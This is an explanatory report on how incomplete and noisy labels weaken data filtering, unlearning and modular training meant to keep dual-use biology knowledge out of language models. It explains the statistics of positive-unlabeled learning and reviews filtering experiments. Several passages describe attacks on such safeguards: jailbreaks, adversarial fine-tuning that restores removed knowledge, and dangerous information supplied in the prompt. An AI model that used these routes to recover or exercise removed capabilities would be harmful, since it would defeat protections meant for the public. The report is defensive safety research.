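# Label noise and partial labeling as a limit on training-time safety interventions

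## What are training-time safety interventions, and what labels do they need?

Training-time safety interventions are changes to how developers train an AI model, meant to keep a particular kind of knowledge or ability out of the finished model. The usual targets are dual-use subjects, such as parts of virology, where the same facts serve both medicine and weapons. The main methods are data filtering, unlearning, concept supervision and modular training. Each needs labels that separate the training examples with the unwanted material from the rest. An expert could label a few thousand documents by hand, but developers train large models on billions or trillions of examples, too many for experts to read.

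### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures the network's error at each position as −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The average loss over medical articles is a rough gauge of the model's medical ability. Much of the evidence on safety interventions consists of such loss measurements, because small experimental models do too badly on exam questions for the scores to mean much. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried medical exam benchmarks on their smaller models and got no usable signal.

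Training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. For each batch of text, an algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the other way: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters and η is the step size. Each example in the batch adds a term to the gradient, and the four interventions differ in how they handle that term. Filtering deletes it, the simplest kind of unlearning reverses its sign, concept supervision adds another term for the concept, and modular training uses it to update only some of the parameters.

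The first and largest stage is pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The model learns to predict each next token, and the text itself supplies the answer, so pretraining needs no labels and any safety labels have to be added. Fine-tuning trains the resulting base model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) points out that the border between the two stages is partly a matter of convention.

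### Refusing and not knowing

Many safeguards are added after pretraining. In refusal training, developers fine-tune a model on examples in which it declines dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves the underlying capability in the weights. Attackers can access that capability with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass the refusal, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal by further fine-tuning. Removal by fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights and downloaded copies can't be recalled.

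Removal is meant to leave nothing in the model to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing ability through further training, called adversarial fine-tuning. Attackers could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, but the filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on the missing material. The models could still use dangerous information that an attacker placed in the prompt, and an attacker with enough data can always teach the subject again. Removal is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers usually measure it by how much training a model needs to relearn the material.

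### The four interventions

In **data filtering**, the label determines whether the model trains on an example at all. In one version of the *Deep Ignorance* pipeline, most documents pass a keyword blocklist, and a small trained classifier scores any document that contains two or more listed terms. The pipeline then removes documents that score above a set threshold. Rathi and Radford instead remove single tokens and keep the rest of the document. Developers of biological models already use filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals and plants), and the makers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

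**Unlearning** uses further training to remove knowledge a model already has, and the labels identify what to remove. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) requires that the updated system no longer show the knowledge or behavior in a given set of examples, and that its performance on unrelated tasks stay the same. The most direct technique is gradient ascent, which updates the model to increase its loss on those examples. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used gradient ascent during pretraining to supplement filtering. They ranked documents by medical content, removed the top 20% of the corpus (counted in tokens), and every 50 training steps took one ascent step on documents from the top 5%. They thus applied ascent, the more drastic treatment, to the documents with the most certain labels. At about one billion parameters, an attacker needed about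 20 times as many tokens of medical text to undo the combination as to undo filtering alone.

**Concept supervision** uses labels to tie a chosen internal unit to a named concept. The standard design is the concept bottleneck model. *Chat-CBM* (2025) writes it as one function that maps the input to a list of concepts people can understand, followed by another that maps those concepts to the answer. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that identifies bird species and has a unit for wing color. If that unit outputs "blue" for a red-winged bird, a person can correct it and so steer the model toward the right species. For safety, developers could watch or switch off a unit tied to a dangerous concept. In its fully supervised form, the method needs a label for every concept on every training example.

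**Modular training** reserves part of the network for the unwanted material, and each example's label determines which parameters it may update. After training, developers delete, or ablate, the reserved part. The main technique is gradient routing, introduced in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024). *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) adapts it to the post-training of language models, the further training that follows pretraining. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) notes that one training run yields two models, the complete one and the ablated one. A developer might give the complete model to vetted biosecurity researchers and the ablated model to everyone else.

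### Forget sets and retain sets

The forget set is the data or domain whose knowledge developers want to keep out of a model, and the retain set is everything the model should still learn. Experiments rarely use real weapons knowledge. Rathi and Radford, for example, used medicine as the forget set and closely tracked biology as part of the retain set, because a crude method that reduces a model's knowledge of medicine will probably also reduce its knowledge of biology, the most closely related field.

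The term "forget set" can mean either the examples on a developer's list or all the examples of that kind in the training data. The difference matters when labels are incomplete. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the two goals separate names. Let D be the training data, S the listed examples, and S-full every example in D that shows the behavior. "Untraining" aims for the model that training on D without S would have produced. "Unlearning", in their stricter sense, aims for the model that training on D without S-full would have produced, even though the developer can supply only S. The two goals are the same when the list is complete. Safety applications nearly always need unlearning, because removing what a model learned from 500 listed documents on a pathogen leaves it about as dangerous as before if it keeps what it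 learned from 5,000 unlisted ones.

### Scoring a labeler

At scale the labels come from a classifier, and the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose it reads 10,000 documents, 400 of which belong to the forget set:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget documents | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Harmless documents | 240 | 9,360 | 9,600 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of forget documents that the classifier flags, which here is 360 of 400, or 90%. The 40 it misses are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are forget documents, which is 360 of 600, or 60%. The other 240 are false positives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the classifier flags, which is 240 of 9,600, or 2.5%. Even a rate this low produces many false positives because there are so many harmless documents. Accuracy is even less useful,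 because this classifier is right 97.2% of the time and one that never flagged anything would be right 96% of the time.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.72.

Most classifiers output a score, and an engineer chooses the threshold above which a document is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more forget documents but also flags more harmless ones. If a lower threshold flags 890 documents and catches 392 of the 400 forget documents, recall rises to 98%, precision falls to 44%, and F1 drops to 0.61. Shilov and colleagues cite the same precision and recall for the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance*. Despite the lower F1, the new threshold may well be better for someone worried about weapons, because it reduces the number of missed forget documents from 40 to 8, although 258 more harmless documents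 are lost. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and a safety team has no particular reason to do the same.

### Labeled forget, labeled retain, unlabeled

A table like the one above is based on knowing the correct label for every document. Nobody knows this for a real corpus, so Shilov and colleagues split the training data into labeled forget data, labeled retain data, and unlabeled data. The two labeled groups contain the examples on which the classifier is confident, and the unlabeled group contains everything uncertain or ambiguous. The unlabeled share can be very large. In their Wikipedia experiment, articles classed as biology were the labeled forget data, 10% of the remaining data was labeled retain data, and the other 90% was unlabeled.

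Every method needs a rule for handling unlabeled data. Filtering methods keep it in the training data, which treats it as harmless. Cloud and colleagues make the same assumption when they compare unlearning methods, counting unlabeled forget stories as retain stories. Shilov and colleagues instead let unlabeled examples update the whole network, while labeled forget examples update only the reserved parameters and labeled retain examples update only the others. Ward and colleagues caution against assuming that unlabeled data is harmless. In their setup, a monitor flags bad behavior, but unflagged behavior is not necessarily good.

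Partial labeling means that only some of the forget examples are labeled, and the rest are mixed into the unlabeled data. Label noise means that some labels are wrong. For a filter, the distinction hardly matters for forget documents, because those with no label and those wrongly marked harmless both go into training. It matters more under the three-way split, where a forget document in the unlabeled data can still update the reserved parameters, which the developer will later delete. If the classifier wrongly puts that document in the labeled retain data, it updates only the parameters that the developer keeps.

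Experimenters can control this directly by taking a fully labeled dataset and hiding a chosen share of the forget examples among the unlabeled ones. Shilov and colleagues call that share the undiscovered forget percentage. It equals the false negative rate (one minus recall) of an imaginary classifier.

### A different problem with nearly the same name

The machine-learning literature mostly uses "partial labels" in a different sense from this report, to mean that each training example comes with a set of candidate labels, only one of which is correct. Feng and An (2019) define partial-label learning this way in *Partial Label Learning with Self-Guided Retraining*. A typical case, from *A Self-paced Regularization Framework for Partial-Label Learning* (2018), is a photograph whose caption names several people, so a face in it could belong to any of them. This is also called superset label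 learning or ambiguous label learning.

Partial-label methods do not carry over easily. *Learning with Proper Partial Labels* (2021) states the key assumption as P(y ∈ s | x, s) = 1, meaning that the true label y of any example x is always in its candidate set s. The definition also excludes candidate sets that contain every possible label. With only two classes, forget and retain, an unmarked document has such a set because it could belong to either class. Positive-unlabeled learning is a closer match, since it assumes that some members of one class are marked and everything else is a mixture of both classes.

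### Why not simply filter?

Cloud and colleagues raise the obvious objection to any method more elaborate than filtering: a developer whose labels are good enough to confine a capability to one part of a network could use the same labels to remove the data. The objection is strong when labels are complete and correct, and they treat filtering as the gold standard in that case. It weakens as labels go missing, because a filtered model trains on each missed document in the ordinary way and nothing in the method compensates. With unlearning and modular training, intervening on the labeled examples might also affect similar examples that nobody labeled. Only experiments with deliberately damaged labels can settle whether this happens, and to what extent. Those experiments need to show which methods fail first when labels are scarce and which keep working.

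## Why are the labels incomplete, noisy and expensive?

Those experiments damage labels on purpose, to imitate failures that real corpora already have. The plainest cause of the real failures is price.

### The cost of a label

Labeling by hand is slow, which makes it expensive. *LINEAGE* (2026) describes an automatic system that sorted about 121,000 scientific papers by type and traced which earlier work they built on. The paper estimates that a person would need 20 to 60 seconds to decide a paper's type and 3 to 10 minutes to trace the work it built on. At $10 an hour, doing the whole job by hand would cost between $63,200 and $208,500. The computing for the automatic system cost $228 to $491.

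Labels cost more when they require an expert, such as a virologist. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a sample budget for labeling opinions in news articles. It assumes €25 an hour for ordinary annotators and €100 for experts, and allows 2.5 minutes to read each new article.

Pretraining corpora are far larger than either project. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), an open web corpus from Essential AI, has 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens. If people spent 20 seconds on each document and earned $10 an hour, reading the corpus once would take 131 million hours and cost $1.3 billion. At the expert rate and the reading speed of the news budget, it would cost nearly €100 billion.

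Labeling with a strong language model is cheaper but still expensive. *SHIELD* (2026), a project on removing personal details from clinical notes, estimates that running a commercial model once over 158 billion tokens of notes would cost about $1.39 million at standard prices. Those notes contain less than 1% as many tokens as Essential-Web.

Developers therefore label a small sample with the strong model and train a smaller model to imitate it, which is called distillation. The SHIELD team labeled about 13,000 notes with a strong model and used them to train one small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Essential AI distilled a 32-billion-parameter model into a half-billion-parameter one, and labeling the corpus still took 512 specialized chips about a week. Rathi and Radford drew their medical labels from the internal features of a 9-billion-parameter model. They judged that model "prohibitively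 expensive" to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so they trained a much smaller classifier on a sample from 128,000 documents.

The label on a given training document is thus usually a small model's prediction of the label a larger model would give. On average, little is lost this way. Essential AI's small classifier came within 3% of its teacher model on a measure of agreement between annotators. But that average covers broad categories such as subject and page type, none of which is as rare as weapons-relevant virology.

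Precision is even lower when the target documents are rare. The classifier in the earlier table had 60% precision when 400 of 10,000 documents belonged to the forget set. If only 40 did, the same classifier would catch 36 of them and wrongly flag 249 others, giving a precision of 13%.

Strictly filtering out a rare category can discard most of the training data and weaken the model. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, an early study of toxic language, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered the web corpus C4 with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more. Removing everything above 0.2 left 85% of the documents, and removing everything above 0.05 left 22%. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on that 22% predicted ordinary web text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on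 unfiltered data.

### Dangerous passages in harmless documents

Most filters label whole documents, and documents mix subjects. One web page in Rathi and Radford's classifier data is about growing vegetables in water, but it includes a sentence on how sterile growing conditions reduce the risk from *E. coli* and salmonella. Suppose a page like this has 1,000 tokens, 40 of them medical. With one label for the whole page, a filter must either remove the 960 harmless tokens along with the medical ones or let all 40 medical tokens through.

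A model can learn a capability from fragments scattered across its training documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, learned from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase, and that its developers could still get basic French out of it. A filter that removed only French documents would have missed those phrases.

Labeling individual tokens reduces the problem but requires more context. For example, the word "virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term, and a labeler can only tell which from the surrounding text.

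### Topics, words and capabilities

C4 also offers a well-documented case of a label that marked the wrong thing. Its makers removed every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, which was originally compiled to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap et al., 2021) grouped 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. The filter also missed hateful text that contained none of the listed words.

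The list disproportionately removed long documents. Dodge and colleagues found that it cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, so the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. This is probably because a long page has more chances to contain a forbidden word, whatever its topic.

Modern classifiers take context into account, but they still label text by topic. Rathi and Radford trained theirs to recognize medical knowledge, although they wanted to remove whatever text makes a model better at medicine. They expect each of these sets to include text that the other doesn't. A hospital's press release about a new wing is medical but teaches almost nothing, while a chemistry lecture might help with pharmacology without naming a drug. Cloud and colleagues make the related point that labels may not cover all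 the data from which a harmful capability arises. Medical text and the text that improves medical ability evidently overlap a lot, because removing the topic removed much of the ability, but the same can't be assumed for every dangerous skill.

### Labels on which people disagree

People disagree about what some labels should be. Welbl and colleagues asked 49 annotators to judge whether passages written by language models were toxic, with at least three people rating each passage. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators chose "not sure" only about 1% of the time, so that option missed most of the disagreement, which was between people who gave definite answers.

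Automatic filters disagree too. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over web text that mentioned named people. A word list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the sentences, depending on the gender and origin of the people named. Perspective API removed between 0.11% and 0.13%. Both are supposed to catch harmful language, so an engineer who picks one also chooses which harms to overlook. Outsiders can rarely check that choice, because most of the recent developers in the paper's survey did not release their filtering code.

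Experts on biological weapons may agree with one another more or less often than Welbl's annotators did, since toxicity is partly a matter of taste. Dual-use material is hard even for experts to label, and Shilov and colleagues list it among the reasons filtering is hard. Two experts can agree on every fact in an explanation of how a virus enters human cells and still label it differently, because they weigh its beneficial and harmful uses differently.

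### When the labeled examples are a random sample

The damage from label errors depends on what makes them likely. The chance of an error may be the same for every example, differ between forget and retain examples, or depend on the example's content.

Missing labels are harmless in one important case, which comes from positive-unlabeled learning. Let x be a document, let y = 1 if it belongs to the forget set, and let s = 1 if it carries a label. Only forget documents get labels, so P(s = 1 | x, y = 0) = 0. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, add the assumption that the labeled documents are a random sample of the forget set. Every forget document then has the same chance c of carrying a label, whatever it contains: P(s = 1 | x, y = 1) = c. It follows that

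P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) · P(s = 1 | x, y = 1) + P(y = 0 | x) · P(s = 1 | x, y = 0)

= c · P(y = 1 | x).

An ordinary classifier trained to tell labeled documents from all the rest estimates the probability that a document is labeled. This is c times the probability that the document belongs to the forget set, so the scores are too low but rank documents correctly. If c is 0.2, a document that scores 0.15 has a 75% chance of belonging to the forget set. No score can exceed 0.2, so the usual cutoff of 0.5 would flag nothing. The correct cutoff is 0.1.

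Averaging the classifier's scores on some held-out labeled documents gives an estimate of c, because these documents certainly belong to the forget set and each should score c. Elkan and Noto tested this on 500 artificial positive examples and 1,000 negative ones, with 20% of the positives labeled. Using 20 held-out labeled examples, they estimated c at 0.193, close to the true value of 0.2.

### When labels are wrong at fixed rates

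A similar result holds for labels that are wrong rather than missing. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, study class-conditional noise, in which the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Let ρ₊ be the share of forget documents marked harmless, ρ₋ the share of harmless documents marked dangerous, and η(x) the true probability that x belongs to the forget set. The probability that x carries a "forget" label is then

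η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) · η(x) + ρ₋.

If the two error rates sum to less than 1, η̃ increases with η, so the order again stays the same. Elkan and Noto's result is the special case with ρ₋ = 0 and ρ₊ = 1 − c.

A classifier trained on noisy labels still needs an adjusted cutoff. Suppose labelers miss 40% of forget documents (ρ₊ = 0.4) and wrongly mark 10% of harmless ones (ρ₋ = 0.1). With a cutoff of 0.5, a classifier trained on these labels flags a document only if its true probability of being a forget document exceeds 0.8, so it misses many. Lowering the cutoff to (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, here 0.35, restores the decisions that clean labels would have given.

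Natarajan and colleagues also correct the training loss directly. For a prediction t and an observed label y of +1 or −1, they replace the loss ℓ(t, y) with

[(1 − ρ₋ᵧ) · ℓ(t, y) − ρᵧ · ℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

where ρᵧ is the error rate for the class y and ρ₋ᵧ the rate for the opposite class. Averaged over the random errors, the new loss equals the loss on the true labels. On an artificial dataset, their methods got more than 88% of test examples right after the experimenters had corrupted 40% of the training labels. The price is data: their guarantee loosens as ρ₊ + ρ₋ approaches 1, so noisier labels call for more examples. The engineer doesn't need to know the error rates in advance and can tune the correction on held-out data.

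### When errors depend on content

Both results require the chance of an error to be independent of a document's content, which is seldom the case in practice. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) write in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that most positive-unlabeled data is biased, for example because labelers pick the class members that are easiest to obtain or most obvious.

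The constant c then becomes a function e(x), called the propensity score, which is the chance that a forget document with content x gets a label. The equation becomes P(s = 1 | x) = e(x) · P(y = 1 | x), and the classifier can now score a less likely forget document above a more likely one. For example, a page from a microbiology textbook might have a 60% chance of belonging to the forget set, and labelers might catch half of the pages like it that do belong, so it scores 0.30. A laboratory protocol in a language the labelers read poorly might have a 95% chance of belonging, but if they catch only 5% of such documents, it scores less than 0.05. The textbook page's score is about six times higher.

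The labels give only the product of the probability that a document is harmful and the probability that a harmful document gets flagged. A low score can therefore mean either that the document is probably harmless or that labelers would probably have overlooked any harm in it. More data of the same kind won't distinguish these cases.

A milder bias can keep the documents in the right order and still make the filter fail. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) covers the case in which labelers are more likely to mark a document the more clearly it belongs to the class. Both factors then rise together, so their product keeps the right order, but the estimate of c is wrong. Suppose half the forget documents are obvious and labelers find 90% of them, while the other half are obscure and labelers find 10%, and no harmless document resembles either kind. The true average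 of c is 0.5. But 90% of the labeled documents are obvious ones, so averaging the scores of labeled documents gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An obscure forget document scores 0.1, which the correction raises to only 12%, so the document goes into training as harmless.

The same applies to wrong labels. When the error rates vary with x, no single correction fits every document, and where the false positive and false negative rates add up to more than 1, a positive label makes it less likely that the document is truly positive. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) concludes that the damage depends on which examples are mislabeled as well as on how many.

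The old web filters made errors of this kind. Dodge and colleagues found that the C4 word list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Some of those removals may have been correct, but the false positive rate is unlikely to have been the same for all three groups. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective API's false positives were concentrated in text containing words for identities. Of the outputs from their most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The bias carried over into the language models, since filtering hurt their predictions most on text about or by marginalized groups.

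*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) presents a test for the bias that compares the real labels with artificial ones drawn at random. Correcting the bias is harder because, according to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, current methods must either estimate the propensity scores or make overly restrictive assumptions about how labelers choose what to label.

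Labeling a random sample of the corpus by hand avoids these assumptions, and *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) mentions it as a way to estimate how common the class is. This is expensive when the class is rare. If one document in a thousand belongs to the forget set, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten. Having experts read the sample at the rates above would cost about €42,000, and ten documents are too few to show much about which kinds the labelers overlook.

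### Errors in the classifier's lessons and errors in its output

These results all concern the labels used to train a classifier. The classifier then labels the corpus, and its mistakes there cause a different kind of harm.

Random errors in the classifier's training labels tend to average out. If 200 of 1,000 similar passages about a pathogen are mislabeled by accident, the 800 correct labels outweigh them. But when the finished classifier misses a harmful document, that document stays in the filtered data, and removing other documents does not cancel its effect. Removing a harmless document by accident matters less, because similar ones usually remain.

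The number of misses also grows with the corpus. If one in 10,000 Essential-Web documents belonged to a forget set, that would be 2.36 million documents, and a classifier with 98% recall would miss about 47,000 of them. It would miss twice as many if the corpus doubled in size, although training the classifier on twice as much data would probably improve it.

Rathi and Radford found that training their classifier on coarse labels, where every token gets the label of its whole document or sentence, made the resulting filter only slightly worse. They also found that randomly flipping the finished classifier's output weakened the filter badly, even at low error rates.

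Averaging removes only the random part of the noise. If labelers consistently overlook the same kind of protocol, the classifier learns to overlook it across the whole corpus. An accuracy score may not reveal this, because the test labels usually come from the same process as the training labels. Where a test label is wrong, a correct classification is also scored as an error. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with its reference labels 11% of the time. They describe those labels as "noisy in systematic ways" and don't want a classifier that matches them perfectly.

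## How well does classifier-based filtering of pretraining data work?

Even with labels this imperfect, filtering can keep a model from learning much of what it otherwise would about a subject. The most detailed evidence on weapons-related text comes from O'Brien and colleagues' experiments with 6.9-billion-parameter models.

### A blocklist followed by a classifier

Their forget set was the science behind WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark on biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The benchmark's makers also released 24,453 papers on those topics and 66,360 on general biology, which supplied the expert labels.

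The first stage of the filter is a list of keywords. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted scientific terms that rarely appear in general text from 15,231 of the forget papers, then checked each term again in isolation. The team kept a term only if forget papers made up at least 40% of its occurrences in the labeled papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" (the family Ebola belongs to) and less helpful terms such as "bioinformatics". 8.42% of pretraining documents contain enough of these terms to go on to the second stage.

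The second stage is a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, a small model designed to analyze text rather than generate it. The team trained it on 198,184 documents. Nearly all the expert-labeled examples were scientific papers, so the team had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and news, which are also found on the web. They also added about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged and Llama 3.3 70B had labeled. The classifier scores long documents in chunks, and the pipeline removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

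The models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text with a larger share of science. The "strong filter" removes every document the blocklist flags in both phases, without using the classifier. The "weak filter" does the same in the first phase but uses the classifier in the second, which reduces the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. Every model trained on the same number of tokens because the team replaced the removed text.

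The two-stage design needs little computation. Keyword matching runs on ordinary processors, and the classifier has to read only about a twelfth of the documents. Building the full pipeline and running it over all the data added 0.83% to the computation for training. The labels were expensive by comparison. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, while the compute contract for all of the project's pretraining runs came to $476,000. A developer with a much larger training run could spread the cost of the labels further, but would need new ones for each new subject.

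### What 44% precision and 98% recall mean here

The precision of 44% and recall of 98% quoted earlier are for the blocklist without the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues measured them on 30,330 test documents, of which 36% were forget documents. The share is far smaller in ordinary web text, so the blocklist's precision must be lower there.

The Llama-labeled web documents give a better estimate. The blocklist had flagged all 74,865 of them, and Llama labeled only 8,538 (11.4%) as forget documents. The table applies both precision figures to a million pretraining documents, 8.42% of which the blocklist flags.

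| Per million documents | At 44% precision | At 11.4% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and removed | 84,200 | 84,200 |
| Forget documents removed | 37,100 | 9,600 |
| Harmless documents lost | 47,100 | 74,600 |
| Forget documents missed, at 98.2% recall | 680 | 175 |

The right-hand column is more realistic, and it also fits another result. When the team ran the classifier on the flagged documents with a much stricter threshold, it removed 0.94% of the pretraining data, or 9,400 documents per million. The two estimates are not independent, however, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

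Even 175 misses per million would mean about 72,000 missed documents across the 410 million in the pretraining corpus. The true number could be much higher, because the blocklist had already flagged every web document in the test set and so could not miss any of them. The 98% recall therefore comes entirely from scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The test set could not include a web page that explained a dangerous procedure in plain language with at most one term from the blocklist.

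Harmless documents removed by mistake are easier to see. Random samples of what the weak filter removed include a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a canceled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues think their false positive rate is probably high, and they chose to remove too much to miss less.

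### What the filtered models still know

A model can score well above chance on WMDP-Bio without reading the questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and three language models that weren't shown the questions all picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273. The researchers dropped those 405 questions and also made a "cloze" version, which leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probabilities that the model gives to each answer separately.

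| | Multiple choice | Cloze | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Both filters lowered the cloze score to about chance, with little or no loss on four general benchmarks. The multiple-choice score stayed about ten points above chance, perhaps because some guessable questions remained. When the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both models' scores rose by about two points and the gap between them remained, so unfamiliarity with the test format does not explain the drop.

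Researchers at Anthropic found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained models on what was left. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is again 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance, or a third. The filtered model showed no significant loss on code, prose or the chemistry and biology questions closest to the removed material.

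By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 46% of the above-chance score on the complete WMDP-Bio benchmark, where accuracy fell from 52.8% to 39.9%. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different models and Anthropic's filter covered more kinds of weapons. In both projects, though, the filtered model kept more than half of the above-chance score on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The cloze results suggest that part of the remaining score reflects test-taking skill rather than knowledge of biology.

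### A better classifier can make a worse filter

Chen and colleagues tried several kinds of classifier before choosing one:

- a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written description of harmful content;
- a much smaller language model fine-tuned on labeled examples;
- a comparison of two models' losses, which flags a document if a model specialized in harmful text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does;
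- fastText, a very cheap classifier that looks at words and pairs of words;
- a search for names from a list of dangerous items.

The researchers had no labeled documents for testing these classifiers, so they generated some. A version of Claude without the usual refusals answered WMDP questions to produce harmful documents, and Claude answered ordinary science questions to produce harmless ones. On this test, the prompted Claude had the highest F1, 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

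Claude was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so the team compared three filters: the small model alone, the small model plus the list of names, and a two-step filter that combined the small model with the prompted Claude. They pretrained models on the output of each. Adding the list of names made no consistent difference. The two-step filter failed, and the model trained on its output scored slightly higher on weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data.

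Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the generated ones they used for testing. They also suspect that a short prompt cannot convey a definition of harm that a model can learn from labeled examples. The first explanation resembles the problem with the blocklist's 98% recall, because the test documents in both projects were unlike much of the text the filter had to sort. Only the pretraining runs, which are the most expensive test available, exposed the bad filter.

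### Relearning the material and looking it up

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did as well as filtering, and better on multiple-choice questions. But further training on encyclopedia text unrelated to weapons quickly disabled it. The same training did not change the filtered models' WMDP scores.

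The filtered models also resisted adversarial fine-tuning much better than models protected by circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues ran this attack with 300 million tokens from the WMDP papers, an amount equal to 0.05% of the models' pretraining data. They acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost, but they think the main obstacle for an attacker is getting good data. When they instead fine-tuned on 80,000 of the documents that their classifier had scored as most dangerous, the models relearned less than they did from the same amount of text in the WMDP papers. An attacker may therefore face the same shortage of expert-selected documents as the developer who built the filter.

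To measure how well filtered models could use information in the prompt, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the WMDP papers. Each question was designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Filtered models did well when given the abstract, so a filtered model with a search tool could still be dangerous. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented filtered models from doing well with the abstract, but no combination of defenses held up when a model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract.

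Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behavior. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of which was pretrained without toxic and otherwise harmful text. The filtered model was safer when neither was attacked. But when the prompt contained examples of compliance, it scored 0.85 for harmful compliance, compared with 0.67 for the unfiltered model. Their explanation is that precise facts come from a few documents, while a willingness to comply can come from almost anywhere. If so, even perfect labels on the harmful documents would not be enough to remove that willingness.

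### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford filter out medical knowledge token by token, using either loss masking or removal. Suppose their classifier marks "inserted the catheter" in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch." With loss masking, the model still reads the whole sentence, but its predictions of the three marked words don't count toward the loss. Removal also replaces those words with a placeholder, so the model learns to predict "before lunch" without seeing them. Masking preserves the context of the harmless words, but the model can still learn something about catheters from how the word affects the text around it.

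They first compared token and document filtering on 521-million-parameter models, removing between 3% and 50% of tokens. At any given level of harm to medical predictions, token filtering harmed biology predictions less than document filtering did.

They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated what fraction of its training compute an unfiltered baseline needs to reach the same loss on medical text as a filtered model. For the largest model, this compute ratio was about 1/7,000 with token removal and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

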